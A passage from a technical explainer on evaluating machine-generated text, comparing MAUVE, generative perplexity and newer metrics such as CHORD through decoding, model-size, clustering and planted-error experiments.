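| Ancestral sampling | 0.882 | 31.89 | 0.2% | 91% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.940 | 14.14 | 0.5% | 87% |
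| Perplexity-matched nonsense | 0.057 | 12.55 | 0.5% | 40% |
| Human | – | 12.60 | 0.2% | 88% |

MAUVE ranked the three ordinary methods in the expected order and gave the nonsense text a very low score. Generative perplexity did neither, even when the target was the human value rather than the lowest value. It ranked greedy decoding above ancestral sampling, because greedy text was 11.3 away from the human value and ancestral samples were 19.3 away. The nonsense text was only 0.05 away, closer than any real system.

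Generative perplexity fails here because it compares human and machine text separately with the scoring model's distribution, and never with each other. Two collections can have the same perplexity and nothing else in common. The share of distinct sequences, which is far simpler to compute than MAUVE, could also have detected the nonsense, because it is less than half the human value.

Metrics based on the model's own probabilities also did poorly. They measure how well a system predicts human text and don't use the text it generates. One, which applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to single-token predictions, ranked greedy decoding the best of the three methods. Another, a version of perplexity adapted to systems that give some tokens zero probability, ranked ancestral sampling above nucleus sampling.

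MAUVE also gave low scores to beam search. In the 2023 version, with GPT-2 Small, beam search scored 0.040 when it kept four partial texts in play, barely above the 0.019 for greedy decoding. Forbidding the model to repeat any four-token sequence raised this to 0.438, still well below ancestral sampling at 0.655. (The 2021 paper has a similar table whose columns appear to be mislabelled.)

The comparison between nucleus and ancestral sampling is less one-sided than the table suggests. For nucleus sampling, the researchers tried four thresholds and reported the one with the highest MAUVE score, while ancestral sampling has no setting to tune. On web pages the gap is too large for this to explain. On stories, where a GPT-2 Medium model trained on a collection called WritingPrompts continued human openings, the threshold decided the order:

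| Decoding method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.920 |
| Top-k sampling, *k* = 500 | 0.919 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.905 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.92 | 0.901 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 0.887 |
| Top-k sampling, *k* = 100 | 0.884 |
| Greedy | 0.005 |

Greedy decoding scored almost as low as a system that shared no clusters with human-written text. Differences of 0.01 or less at the top of the table are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

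A lower, stricter threshold makes the model less likely to write nonsense, but it also excludes more of what people write. MAUVE penalizes both errors, so the threshold with the best MAUVE score is a compromise between them. Someone who wants a few good stories and doesn't mind if they resemble one another might reasonably choose a lower one.

### Model size

Larger models should write more like people. The table shows the scores for the four sizes of GPT-2 on web pages.

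| GPT-2 size | MAUVE, ancestral | MAUVE, nucleus | Generative perplexity, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.589 | 0.878 | 23.8 |
| Medium | 0.373 | 0.915 | 21.1 |
| Large | 0.845 | 0.936 | 13.5 |
| XL | 0.882 | 0.940 | 14.1 |

With nucleus sampling, MAUVE rose with each increase in model size. The last increase, from 0.936 to 0.940, is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that MAUVE can separate the two largest models. Generative perplexity was closer to the human value of 12.6 for GPT-2 Large than for GPT-2 XL, possibly because GPT-2 Large was also the scoring model and should predict its own text well. MAUVE also used GPT-2 Large, as its encoder, but did not give that model's text the highest score.

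With ancestral sampling, the medium model scored far below the small one on MAUVE. Human raters in the same study also preferred the small model's text, and generative perplexity gave the same ranking. The low score apparently reflects a real weakness in the medium model's unlikely tokens, which nucleus sampling removed, rather than a failure of the metric.

The Fréchet distance would have worked nearly as well for these comparisons. In the 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.997 between the two metrics' rankings of the GPT-2 sizes and decoding methods. The case for preferring MAUVE therefore depends heavily on text length.

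### Text length

Pillutla and colleagues also truncated the human and machine texts at various lengths, up to 1,024 tokens. They expected the scores to get worse as the limit rose, because GPT-2's longer continuations tend to wander off topic.

MAUVE fell steadily with length for all four sizes of GPT-2, with both ancestral and nucleus sampling. The Fréchet distance showed the wrong trend described in the previous section for every size with nucleus sampling, and for XL with ancestral sampling. Generative perplexity mostly gave the expected trend, but with nucleus sampling it rose and fell irregularly for the small and large models. The metrics based on the model's own probabilities stayed constant.

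This test is weaker than the ones on decoding and size, because nobody rated these texts at different lengths. A falling score could mean that the later parts are worse, but a longer text also gives any metric more evidence that a machine wrote it, so the score could fall even if the quality stays the same. MAUVE's trend is still more plausible than the Fréchet distance's.

### Agreement with trained classifiers

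The researchers had no human ratings for news and stories, so they used classifiers trained to tell human text from machine text. If a classifier is often wrong about a system's texts, those texts must be hard to distinguish from human ones. The method takes a lot of computation because each system needs its own trained classifier.

The table gives Spearman correlations between several metrics and the classifiers' accuracy. A higher value means the metric gave better scores to systems whose texts were harder to detect.

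| Metric | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.956 | 0.893 |
| Generative perplexity | 0.468 | 0.643 |
| Share of texts that end in repetition | 0.792 | 0.250 |
| Distinct four-token sequences | 0.653 | 0.750 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.516 | 0.857 |

MAUVE had the highest correlation in both cases, but the result for stories is less impressive than it looks. The seven decoding methods in the table of story scores include greedy decoding, which any reasonable metric should rank last. Without greedy decoding, the published figures give a correlation of 0.83. The classifier also used vectors from GPT-2 Large, the same encoder that MAUVE uses, so both would miss anything those vectors don't capture. With the half-counts added in the 2023 version, MAUVE and Self-BLEU tied at 0.905.

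The news result is stronger because it covers three sizes of Grover as well as several decoding methods, but 0.956 is the highest of eight correlations, one for each classifier the researchers tried. Classifiers built on Grover gave 0.925 to 0.956, those built on GPT-2 0.822 to 0.831, and those built on BERT 0.803 and 0.817. The BERT classifiers are the most independent check because BERT neither generated the texts nor served as MAUVE's encoder. A correlation of about 0.8 is well above what generative perplexity achieved with the best classifier.

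The individual news scores also show how little a MAUVE score means in isolation. Here "detected" is the accuracy of a classifier built on Grover, where guessing would give 50%:

| Grover size | Ancestral: MAUVE | Ancestral: detected | Nucleus: MAUVE | Nucleus: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.700 | 99.93% | 0.701 | 99.95% |
| Large | 0.794 | 99.45% | 0.750 | 98.48% |
| Mega | 0.808 | 97.30% | 0.813 | 88.68% |

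The classifier detected the smallest model's articles almost every time, although a score of 0.7 might suggest mostly human-like text. Switching the largest model from ancestral to nucleus sampling more than quadrupled the classifier's error rate, from 2.7% to 11.3%, but raised MAUVE by only 0.005. For the middle model, MAUVE was higher with ancestral sampling, even though nucleus samples were slightly harder for the classifier to detect.

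The two measures can disagree because a classifier can use any small giveaway in a single article, while MAUVE detects only differences that change how many texts fall into each cluster. An article with an odd phrase may still fall into the same cluster as human-written articles on its subject.

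## Why clustering works in MAUVE, and how settings change the score

MAUVE's definition compares the probability of every possible text under two distributions, but its software compares only how many texts fall into each cluster. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, argue that this shortcut is a poor approximation but the main reason the metric works. In their view, MAUVE's new idea, the area under the curve of two divergences, adds little. Pillutla and colleagues replied in their 2023 paper that the encoder, not the clustering, matters most.

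### Differences inside a cluster

The KL divergence between two distributions of text splits exactly into two parts:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = KL between the cluster shares + average KL within the clusters

The software computes only the first part. The second part can't be negative, so comparing cluster counts can underestimate the difference between the two distributions but can't overestimate it, apart from sampling error.

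Suppose people and a machine each write half light and half dark stories. People's light stories are spread evenly over four plots, while the machine's all use one of those plots. If one cluster holds all the light stories and another holds all the dark ones, both divergences are zero and MAUVE is 1. If each plot is counted separately, the divergence that measures the machine's excess is 0.5 ln 4, or about 0.69. Collecting more stories wouldn't reveal this difference, but using finer clusters might.

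Pimentel and colleagues tested how well cluster shares track the real probabilities of texts. GPT-2 can compute the probability of any text it has generated, so they compared that probability with two estimates. The first was the share of machine texts in the same cluster, and the second came from a 5-gram model, which was fitted to the generated texts and predicts each word from the four before it. The 5-gram estimates correlated strongly with the real probabilities for all four sizes of GPT-2, but the cluster shares correlated negatively.

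The comparison is partly unfair, because text length alone could account for much of the 5-gram model's success. A text's probability is a product with one factor per token, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. The 5-gram estimate shrinks in the same way, but a cluster's share does not. Still, the result shows that a cluster's share cannot stand in for the probability of the texts in it.

### The choice of divergence

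To test whether a poor approximation hurts the metric, Pimentel and colleagues compared eight systems (the four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and nucleus sampling), using the human ratings collected for the original MAUVE paper. They computed five divergences: KL in each direction, the exponential of one of these (which ranks systems as perplexity does), Jensen–Shannon, and MAUVE's area. They estimated each divergence both from 5-gram models fitted to the human and machine texts and from 500 clusters of GPT-2 XL vectors.

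All five measures agreed better with human judgments and varied less between runs when computed from clusters. With clusters, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), the measure of excess, did slightly better than MAUVE's area.

Pillutla and colleagues found much the same. On the same clusters, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and several other measures ranked the systems exactly as MAUVE did. These included the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between cluster shares. Only the frontier integral, which averages the two divergences over all mixtures of human and machine text, gave a slightly different ranking. It agreed better with people's judgements of how human-like the texts were (0.929 against 0.857 for MAUVE).

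Those two figures are worst-case Spearman correlations. Pillutla and colleagues move each system's score up or down by one standard deviation across five runs and report the lowest resulting correlation. MAUVE's correlation is 0.952 when calculated from the published average scores, but two near ties bring the worst case down to 0.857. One is between GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling (0.908) and GPT-2 Small with nucleus sampling (0.906), and the other is between the two best systems (0.955 and 0.952). The frontier integral's whole advantage comes from separating the first pair clearly, and one pair can make that much difference because there are only eight systems.

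### Encoder or clustering?

Pimentel and colleagues compared a version that uses an encoder and clusters the vectors with a 5-gram version that does neither, so their experiment can't show which step helped. Pillutla and colleagues therefore kept the encoder and removed the clustering.

The alternatives to clustering all estimate how likely a text is under the human distribution relative to the machine's. The simplest uses the text's nearest neighbours in the pooled collection. If 2 of the 10 nearest are human and 8 are machine-written, the estimated ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. A second method weights texts smoothly by distance instead of counting neighbours, a third trains a classifier on the vectors, and a fourth fits a bell curve to each collection. Each method then computes the divergences from these ratios.

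Three other versions of MAUVE don't use learned vectors. Two measure similarity between texts by shared strings of tokens, and the third uses a language model's probabilities directly. The table gives the worst-case correlations with people's ranking of how human-like the eight systems are.

| Text representation | Estimation method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 vectors | 500 clusters (default) | 0.857 |
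| GPT-2 vectors | Classifier | 0.857 |
| GPT-2 vectors | Nearest neighbours, smooth weighting or bell curves | At least 0.857 at best settings |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | MAUVE | 0.928 |
| Shared runs of three tokens | Nearest neighbours | 0.500 |
| Shared sequences of five tokens, gaps allowed | Nearest neighbours | 0.286 |
| None | Model probabilities | 0.371 |

Good vectors gave good results with or without clusters, which supports Pillutla and colleagues. But their tests put the versions without learned vectors at a disadvantage. To save time, they used only 800 texts for one string method and 200 for the other, compared with 5,000 for the default. The probability-based version used GPT-2 XL as a stand-in for the human distribution. Text produced by GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling matches that stand-in by construction, so this version was bound to overrate that model's text.

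Clustering has practical advantages even if it isn't essential. The nearest-neighbour, smooth-weighting and bell-curve methods worked only after Pillutla and colleagues had cut the vectors from over a thousand numbers to a few dozen or fewer, and the bell-curve method did much worse with 100 numbers. The classifier's scores didn't reflect people's preference for GPT-2 Small's ancestral samples over GPT-2 Medium's. The transport cost moved in the wrong direction as texts got longer, and clustering corrected this (see the section on corpus metrics), so clustering seems to do more than save computing time.

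The two groups disagree less than the word "refute" in the 2023 paper suggests. Pimentel and colleagues attribute MAUVE's success to clusters built from a language model's vectors, not to clustering in general, and both groups find that the choice of divergence hardly matters. Most likely, the vectors supply most of the useful information and the clusters provide a stable way to compare them. However, both groups used the same human ratings of GPT-2 text, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and their findings may not hold for current models.

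### What the clusters separate

Pimentel and colleagues also examined what puts two texts into different clusters. They labelled each cluster with the most common category among its training texts and used the labels to predict the categories of new texts. With many clusters, the labels predicted whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, even when the clusters came from ordinary web pages. The labels predicted the author of a news article or the topic of a forum post only when the clusters came from the same collection as the texts. The vectors contain information about style and subject, but the clusters reflect it only if it is among the main differences between the texts used to form them.

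Their second test edited human texts. They compared 2,500 unedited web texts with 2,500 others, changing the second set in five ways:

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference. All the cluster-based divergences placed these texts closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output.
- Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect than removing the articles.
- Exchanging the first halves of texts at random, so that the beginnings no longer fitted the endings, also increased the distance.
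- Removing all common function words, such as "that" and "so", made the texts look completely different from the originals.
- Shuffling the words within each text had a similarly large effect.

The edits ranked in the same order under all five divergences. Pimentel and colleagues conjecture that clusters work well for evaluating good generators because they are sensitive to coherence but not to surface details. Modern models seldom leave out articles such as "the", so a metric loses little by missing that error. They also point out that anyone who knows which faults the clusters miss can exploit this.

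### How many texts and how many clusters

Too few clusters hide real differences, as with the four plots, but with too many, each cluster holds only a handful of texts and the counts differ by chance.

Pillutla and colleagues derived limits on both errors for the frontier integral, which ranges from 0 to 1. For *k* clusters and *n* texts per side, the sampling error grows no faster than about √(*k*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. If the clusters ideally group texts with similar ratios of human to machine probability, the limit on the grouping error is proportional to 1/*k* and equals 0.004 for 500 clusters. Those ratios are unknown, and k-means groups texts by their vectors instead, so its grouping error could be much larger.

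Balancing the two limits gives a number of clusters proportional to the cube root of *n*. The cube root of 5,000 is about 17, far below the 500 clusters in the experiments. But the theory is too loose to show how many clusters to use. With the paper's constants, the limit on sampling error for 5,000 texts and 500 clusters is about 29, for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Pillutla and colleagues also show that the error is smaller when a few clusters hold most of the texts, and they use this to justify using more clusters.

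A simpler calculation shows how chance affects the score. Even if a machine wrote exactly like people, its cluster counts would differ from the human counts because both come from random samples. The expected Jensen–Shannon divergence is about *k*/(4*n*), or 0.025 for 500 clusters and 5,000 texts. The table converts this into approximate MAUVE scores, with *c* = 5 and no smoothing.

| Texts per side | Clusters | Expected score of a perfect imitator |
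|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.88 |

The practical maximum score in the original experiments was therefore about 0.96. GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling scored 0.940, which is closer to that maximum than to 1. With 1,000 clusters, the same system would get a different score for the same text.

The ranking of systems is much more stable than their scores. In the original 2021 experiments, rankings from different clustering settings had a correlation of about 0.99. This supports comparing systems under a single setting, but scores from different settings still aren't comparable.

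In the software's documentation, Pillutla and colleagues warn that small samples usually raise the score and make it vary more between runs. According to the table, however, a smaller sample should lower the score if the number of clusters stays the same. The difference is probably because the software sets the number of clusters to a tenth of the number of texts by default. Chance then has about the same effect at every sample size, but a small sample gets coarser clusters, which hide real differences and so raise the score. In the documentation's demonstration, GPT-2 XL scores 0.9917 with 100 texts per side, truncated to 256 tokens.

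Advice on the minimum sample size differs. The documentation recommends at least a few thousand texts per side, and the 2023 paper recommends at least 1,000. *Update the description in README*, a guide to the metric from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, suggests at least 500 to 1,000. The documentation's stricter advice is safer, because 500 texts give only 50 clusters with the default setting. For more than 5,000 texts, the documentation suggests capping the clusters at 500 if the calculation is slow. The cap also raises the ceiling, as the table shows, so it has to be the same for every system.

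### Empty clusters and smoothing

Some clusters contain only human texts or only model texts, so the 2023 version of MAUVE adds 0.5 to the count of each kind in every cluster. Pillutla and colleagues found that 2% to 8% of the raw counts were zero for GPT-2 with ancestral or nucleus sampling, and 29% to 37% with greedy decoding.

Adding half a text to each cluster's human and model counts raises the score by bringing the two distributions closer together. The score rose from 0.373 to 0.446 for GPT-2 Medium with ancestral sampling, but by only 0.015 for GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling.

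In simulations with known distributions, smoothing brought the estimated frontier integral closer to its true value, especially when there were many clusters relative to the number of texts. The best amount to add to each cluster's count depended on the distributions. Pillutla and colleagues recommend adding half a text as a rule of thumb, while Pimentel and colleagues added a whole one. The software returns both the smoothed and the unsmoothed score, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "MAUVE".

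### The constant *c* and the ends of the scale

A larger *c* gives a lower score for the same divergences. The machine from the previous section that writes 80% light stories scores 0.99 with *c* = 1, 0.88 with *c* = 5 and 0.68 with *c* = 10.

Near 1, the MAUVE score changes little as the divergence shrinks. At *c* = 5, halving the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the score from about 0.977 to 0.994. Halving it again adds only about 0.005, which is no more than the variation between runs. Pillutla and colleagues advise raising *c* if every system scores around 0.995, but they note that this also increases the variation between runs. Raising *c* spreads the scores out without adding information, so reducing the uncertainty would take more texts.

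One recommendation is to lower *c* if every score is below about 0.4, but this helps only if the human and machine texts share some clusters. Suppose the human texts are ghost stories, one machine writes competent sea stories and another writes gibberish. If neither machine shares a cluster with the human texts, both score about 0.004 without smoothing, because the divergences treat clusters as unordered categories and count a neighbouring cluster as no closer than a distant one. Lowering *c* then raises both scores by the same amount, so it can't show which machine is better.

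### Random runs

Scores vary between runs because the sampled texts and the starting centres of k-means are random. In the 2023 experiments, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.002 to 0.005 for nucleus sampling and up to 0.018 for ancestral sampling.

A gap of 0.002 between two systems is therefore no basis for ranking them. Pillutla and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation as well as the average, and using more texts or more runs when the difference is small. Hugging Face says its version picks a new random start for k-means by default, so two runs on identical texts can give different scores. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a single seed could happen to favour one system.

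### Encoders and reference texts

Changing the encoder mostly preserves MAUVE's ranking. On GPT-2's continuations of web pages, Pillutla and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.962 between MAUVE scores from GPT-2 vectors and from RoBERTa vectors. With RoBERTa vectors, however, the scores did not match people's preference for GPT-2 Small over GPT-2 Medium with ancestral sampling, and the highest-scoring nucleus threshold for GPT-2 Large was different.

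An encoder might give higher scores to text from its own model. In a test with news articles by GPT-2 and Grover, both models' vectors placed Grover's articles closer than GPT-2's to human ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.971. This is good evidence against a strong bias, at least for these two models. Even so, GPT-2 Large's articles scored higher than GPT-2 XL's with Grover's vectors.

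Encoders can produce highly correlated scores and still detect different faults. Scores from averaged GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.993 with scores from GPT-2, higher than RoBERTa's. Yet these vectors ignore word order, so shuffling the words within every text would leave the score unchanged. The eight systems didn't differ in a way that exposed this limitation.

Preparing the human texts takes as much care as choosing the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues' results with shortened texts show that a difference in length alone can look like a difference in writing, so the human and generated texts need the same length limit. Pillutla and colleagues recommend texts of at least 256 tokens, and preferably 512, because the score may miss differences between shorter ones. The software's instructions are written for texts that include the shared prompt, which makes the human and generated texts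 more alike, especially when the continuations are short.

### Comparing and reporting scores

For these reasons, MAUVE scores from different papers are hard to compare. Hugging Face quotes a range of 0.88 to 0.94 from the original paper, but those are the scores for nucleus sampling on web pages, and greedy decoding scored close to 0.

Researchers who try to follow the same procedure can still end up with different settings. Pimentel and colleagues modelled their experiments on the original ones but used prompts of 10 words instead of 35 tokens, cut texts at 512 tokens instead of 1,024, and took vectors from GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-2 Large. Neither set of choices is wrong, but a gap between their scores and the original ones would not be evidence of a difference between the systems.

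To compare a new system with an old one, a researcher should therefore obtain texts from both and score them with identical settings. The researcher should report the number of texts per side, their length limit, whether they include the prompt, the source of the human texts, the encoder, the number of clusters, the scaling constant *c*, the smoothing and the software version, along with the mean and standard deviation of the score over several runs. Scoring a second, separate set of human texts in the same way takes little extra work and shows how high a score the chosen settings allow.

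## Tests with planted errors

To find out which faults a metric can detect, researchers take good text, damage it in a known way and check whether the score gets worse. Nobody has to rate the damaged texts, because they are worse by design. Each test uses one kind of damage, so a failure points to a particular weakness, whereas a low correlation with human ratings can have many causes.

### The need for a harmless edit

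Suppose a story contains the sentence "The keeper let the lamp go out, so the ship struck the rocks." A researcher changes it to "The ship struck the rocks, so the keeper let the lamp go out", and the score falls. The score may have fallen because cause and effect were reversed, or because any change in wording lowers it. Testing a paraphrase such as "The ship hit the rocks because the keeper had let the lamp die" helps to separate the two explanations. If the paraphrase lowers the score just as much, the first result is not evidence that the metric is sensitive to causal order.

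Without harmless edits as a control, a useless metric that gave 1 to unedited text and 0 to everything else would detect every planted error. Harmless edits aren't enough on their own either, because a metric that always returns the same score is perfectly robust to them, as Guan and colleagues point out.

OpenMEVA, a benchmark for metrics that score stories, damages human-written stories in eight ways and separately makes harmless changes, such as paraphrases and small typos. For each kind of edit, it measures the correlation between a metric's score and whether a story is the original or the edited version. This correlation should be high for damage and near zero for harmless changes.

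Generative perplexity did the opposite. With a GPT-2 model further trained on short stories, its correlation was 0.16 for faulty causes and 0.27 for paraphrases. UNION, a classifier trained on damaged stories, had a correlation of 0.17 for contradictions and 0.60 for typos in fewer than 2% of the words. Each figure comes from a different set of stories, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 0.17 and 0.60 is hard to explain that way.

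### Eighteen kinds of damage

Tianxing He and colleagues tested many more metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, though without a paraphrase control. For open-ended text, they tested MAUVE and two kinds of perplexity on 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. They used half of the paragraphs as MAUVE's human collection and damaged the other half. If they had used the same paragraphs for both, the undamaged text would have scored exactly 1, and any edit would have lowered the score. On translations and news summaries, they tested BERTScore, MoverScore, BLEU, ROUGE and several trained metrics.

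Ten kinds of damage affect fluency, such as removing articles, repeating words or cutting off the end of a text. Eight affect consistency, such as switching sentences, negating them or exchanging names. The researchers applied most of them at several strengths. A metric failed if its score didn't keep falling as the damage increased.

Most metrics passed most tests, and the researchers list no failure for MoverScore. BLEU passed every test on translations, even though it agrees less well with human raters on translations than BERTScore and similar metrics do. Passing therefore rules out particular faults in a metric but doesn't show that the metric is good overall.

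Other tests targeted the design of a particular metric. Generative perplexity, where lower is better, was 25.6 for human paragraphs but 4.5 for random strings of the ten most common four-token phrases. It also favoured text from models related to the scoring model. When GPT-2 Small was the scorer, text from a further-trained GPT-2 Small had a lower perplexity (21.1) than text from the Large version (24.4). When a separate model, OPT, was the scorer, the Small text had a higher perplexity (24.2) than the Large text (17.2).

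UniEval, a trained metric that scores summaries by answering yes-or-no questions about them, gave human summaries an average of 0.864 but gave 0.905 to a fake summary consisting only of a statement that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. ROUGE-L gave the same text less than half the score of a human summary, so a simple word-overlap metric can expose this trick.

### Why BERTScore can miss a cut-off ending

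On news summaries of about three sentences, BERTScore's F1 didn't fall steadily as the researchers cut more text from the end. Recall fell, but precision rose and cancelled the loss. For example, if a cut raises precision from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.72, F1 stays at 0.80.

The researchers suspect that summaries of the same article resemble each other most near the beginning, so cutting the end would remove the tokens with the worst matches. Every metric passed on single-sentence translations, where the candidate and reference differ by only a few words.

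The study recommends reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Recall alone can be inflated by adding text. Submitting the whole article as its summary raised recall from 0.266 to 0.332 but lowered F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. The study didn't test BERTScore on stories, but an unfinished story could score higher on precision if its opening is closer to the reference than its ending would have been.

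### Ten bad tokens at the start, middle or end

Researchers tested MAUVE by replacing ten consecutive tokens in every paragraph, about 4% of the text, with random tokens. In a second version, they shuffled the ten tokens instead. The table gives MAUVE scores with three encoders. One of them, ELECTRA, is a relative of BERT trained to spot tokens that another model had swapped into a text.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
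|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens, start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens, middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens, end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens, start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens, middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens, end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

With GPT-2, the default encoder, gibberish at the start of the text lowered the MAUVE score by only 0.012, little more than the variation between runs. The same gibberish at the end lowered the score almost to its minimum, even though the other 96% of the text was still human-written.

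The likely cause is that MAUVE represents a whole text by the vector of its last token. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so only this token's vector can draw on the entire text, but in practice it mostly reflects recent words. The researchers examined GPT-2's attention, the weights with which it combines information from other tokens. Apart from the first token, the largest weights were on nearby tokens. RoBERTa, which reads in both directions, attended to particular tokens wherever they appeared. The researchers looked at only two paragraphs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

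The same bias may explain why the MAUVE score with GPT-2 fell after the smallest truncation and then stayed about the same, however much more text the researchers removed.

### Replacing GPT-2

As a remedy, He and colleagues tested different encoders. RoBERTa and ELECTRA were both sensitive to errors in every position, but they may be too sensitive, since ten random tokens brought both scores to 0.1 or less. This test also closely resembles ELECTRA's training task. MAUVE with ELECTRA penalized missing articles and prepositions more heavily than other metrics did, and the researchers think it needs recalibrating.

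Switching whole sentences was harder to detect. The researchers left the last sentence in place so that GPT-2's bias towards the end of a text couldn't determine the result. MAUVE failed with GPT-2 and RoBERTa and passed only with ELECTRA. The researchers suggest reporting generative perplexity alongside MAUVE if RoBERTa is the encoder.

An encoder trained specifically to represent passages can have the opposite bias, giving more weight to the beginning of a text. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them. Changes at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the vectors of full texts with those of their parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large,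 the similarity to the full text on one dataset was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

### Nine kinds of damage with matched paraphrases

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues added the missing control. They took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, and damaged them in nine ways. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote four kinds of damage:

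- **Contradiction:** a sentence conflicts with another one in the passage.
- **Reversed cause:** a cause and its effect change places.
- **Broken transition:** a fluent sentence doesn't follow from what came before.
- **Topic drift:** a sentence leaves the subject.

Simple rules produced the other five by reordering sentences, shuffling the words within sentences, repeating sentences, or replacing them with sentences from diffusion language models or unrelated human documents.

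The same editing model also paraphrased sentences without changing their claims. It rewrote one, two or three sentences per passage whether it was paraphrasing or adding one of its four kinds of damage, so the amount of editing matched.

Metrics have different scales, so the researchers expressed each result in units of normal variation:

*z* = (*s* − *μ*₀) / *σ*₀

Here *s* is the distance between the edited passages and a separate collection of human text, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance between random samples of human text. Damage counted as detected if its *z* was higher than that of the most heavily paraphrased passages, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero.

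The table gives *z* for the strongest version of each kind of damage, and an asterisk marks detection. For MAUVE, the researchers used the frontier integral because the usual score flattens out when the gap is large. MiniLM is a small sentence encoder, here combined with the kernel distance. CHORD is the researchers' own metric.

| Edit | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | Kernel distance, MiniLM | CHORD |
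|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Reversed cause | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 25.6* |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 84.3* |
| Broken transition | 21.0 | 3.7 | 33.3* | 331* |
| Topic drift | 18.9 | 2.4 | 4.9* | 79.7* |
| Reordered sentences | 24.5 | 13.7* | −0.3 | 358* |
| Shuffled words | 1.1 | 72.5* | 0.4 | 740* |
| Repeated sentences | 56.5* | 89.7* | 18.9* | 857* |
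| Diffusion-model sentences | 35.8* | 81.2* | 69.5* | 1,150* |
| Sentences from other documents | 44.9* | 76.2* | 62.5* | 1,082* |

MAUVE with GPT-2 responded almost equally to contradictions (27.6) and harmless paraphrases (27.3). Without the paraphrases as a control, the 27.6 would have looked like clear detection of contradictions. With ELECTRA, MAUVE responded less to paraphrases and detected reordered sentences, but it still missed contradictions and reversed causes.

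The 27.3 may not be due to paraphrasing itself, though. If GPT-2's vectors were sensitive to paraphrasing, rewriting more sentences should have raised the figure, but it was 27.8 for one sentence and 27.3 for three. Everything the editing model wrote, harmful or not, scored between 17 and 32 at the weakest and strongest levels, while mild reordering or shuffling by rule scored about 1 or less. The editing model may have left a trace in all its texts, perhaps near the end, where GPT-2's vectors are most sensitive. If so, 27.3 isn't a general measure of how MAUVE treats paraphrases, although MAUVE still failed to distinguish contradictions from harmless edits in this test.

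### Asking about coherence

CHORD (Coherence-aware Hidden-state Open-generation Reference Distance) places each passage in a prompt that asks a language model for the passage's meaning in one word, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". It then takes the hidden state (the model's internal vector) of the prompt's last token from the third-to-last layer, without generating the word.

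The standard version uses Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, and each vector has 5,120 numbers. CHORD then compares the human and machine vectors using kernel distance, whose formula is in the section on comparing collections.

CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage at full strength. Reversed causes were the hardest to detect, and CHORD missed them when the editing model had reversed a cause in only one sentence per passage. A version with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B missed reversed causes even at full strength. Versions with Gemma-2-27B and Mistral Small 24B, which come from other developers, detected all nine kinds with the same prompt.

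The prompt also reduces the bias towards the end of a text, because the last token now belongs to the question rather than the passage. Liu and colleagues inserted one off-topic sentence at the start, middle or end of each passage, using Qwen3.5-9B as the encoder. They measured how far the response to this sentence exceeded the response to a paraphrase. Without a prompt, this margin was 16.4 times as large at the end as at the start. The ratio was 1.7 with the coherence prompt and 2.3 with a prompt that didn't mention coherence. These results are better evidence that last-token vectors favour recent words than the two attention patterns are, and they show that the bias isn't limited to GPT-2.

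### Encoder against distance

CHORD differs from MAUVE in its vectors and its distance. To separate the effects of these two differences, Liu and colleagues combined four encoders (Qwen with the coherence prompt, GPT-2, ELECTRA and BERT) with four distances (kernel, Fréchet, MAUVE's cluster comparison and energy distance, which is based on average distances between texts).

CHORD's kernel distance detected only three of the nine kinds of damage when it used GPT-2's vectors, the same number as MAUVE with GPT-2. MAUVE's clusters detected all nine when they used Qwen's vectors. Across the 16 combinations, the choice of encoder affected the results far more than the choice of distance, though kernel distance detected contradictions with fewer texts and varied less between samples.

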